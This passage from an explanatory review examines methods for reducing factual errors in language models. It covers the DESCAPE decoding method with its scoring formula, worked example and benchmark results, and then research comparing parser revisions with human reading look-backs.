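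Ryu and colleagues also use it to find errors. In wrong answers, tokens in the false part had very high values more often than other tokens, and the researchers interpret these spikes as a warning. But the other tokens include function words, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a true name would produce the same spike as a false one. Snel and Oh's figures for entropy have the same weakness.

### Steering with the signal

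The decoding method, DESCAPE, uses beam search and adjusts each candidate's score, much as gaze-guided generation does with predicted reading times:

$$\text{score}(v) = \ln p(v) - 0.5 \times \max(0,\ \delta_t(v) - 3) + 0.3 \times [\,0.5 \le \delta_t(v) < 3\,]$$

The square bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a candidate gets a bonus for a moderate signal and a penalty for a very high one.

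A published example uses the question of which Northern European country has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. The model's most probable answer starts with Finland, but the right answer is Estonia. If "Finland" has a probability of 0.6 and a signal of 6, and "Estonia" has a probability of 0.25 and a signal of 2, then Finland's score is −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 and Estonia's is −1.4 + 0.3 = −1.1, so Estonia wins.

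The formula also penalises correct answers. "Tupelo", with a signal of 4.5, loses 0.75 points, but its probability of 0.9 keeps it far ahead of "Memphis". The formula gives Fenwick's invented birthplace a bonus. This agrees with Ryu and colleagues' account of the method, which is mainly for cases where the model has the knowledge but is about to write something else, not for facts it never learned.

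Computing the signal exactly would require running the model twice for every token, so DESCAPE trains a small probe to estimate it from the model's internal values and the candidate token. The table compares DESCAPE with ordinary beam search, the fairest baseline because DESCAPE also uses beam search. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Llama, beam search | Llama, DESCAPE | Mistral, beam search | Mistral, DESCAPE | Qwen, beam search | Qwen, DESCAPE |
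|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.9 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 42.2 |
| FreshQA (current facts, lenient marking) | 33.8 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 33.7 | 31.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 44.9 | 67.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| Natural Questions | 24.4 | 23.4 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

DESCAPE did better in 9 of the 15 comparisons, mostly by a small margin. It gained 22 points on Llama's biographies but nothing on those of the other two models. On TruthfulQA, where the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, Llama improved only because more of its answers were informative. The truthful share fell slightly, from 63.6% to 62.0%. Llama also wrote much longer answers with DESCAPE, which lowers its scores on the last two benchmarks because they compare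 the wording with a short reference answer. When Ryu and colleagues counted any answer that contained the right name, DESCAPE beat beam search with Llama on TriviaQA but not on Natural Questions.

The signal was weakest in Qwen, where the effect of switching off layers was spread over much of the network. The probe's estimates also tracked the exact signal less closely in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.63 at the spikes, compared with 0.85 in Llama. A method that depends on facts being stored in a few neighbouring layers may not work for every model.

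It is also unclear how much the signal itself contributes to the improvement. On TruthfulQA, the approximate version scored higher than the exact one in all three models (48.5 compared with 46.7 for Llama). If the signal were responsible for the gains, the exact version should do at least as well. The thresholds are also puzzling. When Ryu and colleagues compared parts of the network, the signal averaged 9.9 higher at factual tokens than at function words, so a typical fact falls far into the range that DESCAPE penalises.

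The penalties rarely do harm at a single step. When the right token was already the most probable, it stayed so after the penalties at least 98% of the time. The probe wrongly treated 3% to 6% of harmless candidates as risky. The damage can add up over a whole answer. On HotpotQA, DESCAPE lost about 15% of the answers that beam search got right, although it gained slightly more elsewhere. The method takes only 10% longer per token than choosing the most probable token each time. Computing the exact signal instead roughly doubles the time.

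### Revising where people look back

All these methods try to prevent an error or replace a sentence soon after writing it. A program could also go back and revise, and data on where human readers look back might help determine when it should. *Revising with a Backward Glance* tests this idea on programs that analyse grammar. Madureira, Çelikkol and Schlangen gave the programs texts one word at a time and recorded when a new word made them change an earlier label. In the earlier sentence about the hiker and the dog, for example, such a program might change its label for "the dog" at "was", where many readers look back.

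The researchers compared these revisions with first-pass eye movements from six collections in five languages, including the Provo and Potsdam texts. Words that people often looked back from were generally more likely to cause a revision, and words they often skipped were less likely to. This was true of two quite different kinds of program, and mostly true of the revisions that brought the labels closer to the final analysis.

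The relationship was too weak to use for controlling a program. A statistical model that used look-backs, skips and a word's position typically reached an AUC of about 0.7, and no threshold cleanly separated words with revisions from those without. In most tests, the dependency parsers also revised their output at more than half of the words, so many of their revisions were unrelated to real difficulty.

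The study's predictors did not include surprisal, so it doesn't show whether surprisal would have predicted the same revisions. They also did not include word length or frequency, although people tend to skip short, common words. Madureira and colleagues suggest that these properties could replace skips and would be easier to obtain. Look-backs may add something to surprisal, since surprisal greatly underestimates rereading in garden-path sentences. But a system writing new text has no reader to observe, so it would need a second program to predict look-backs, and Säuberli and colleagues' gaze model was poor at predicting go-past time.

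Later systems that revise their own text have used other signals. Ryu and colleagues mention DSVD, a 2025 method that goes back to an earlier point when it detects a wrong token. They also tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its finished answer and rewrites it. Self-Refine raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 44.4 to 46.6 but took about seven times as long per token. No study found so far has trained a text generator to revise its statements at the points where people look back while reading.

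Ordinary look-backs are probably the wrong data for training a program when to revise. In newspapers and stories, people mostly look back to words that support the current one, so a program that copied them would stop to revise many correct sentences. The misprint experiment offers a better example to copy, because readers there returned to a word when changing it would repair the sentence.
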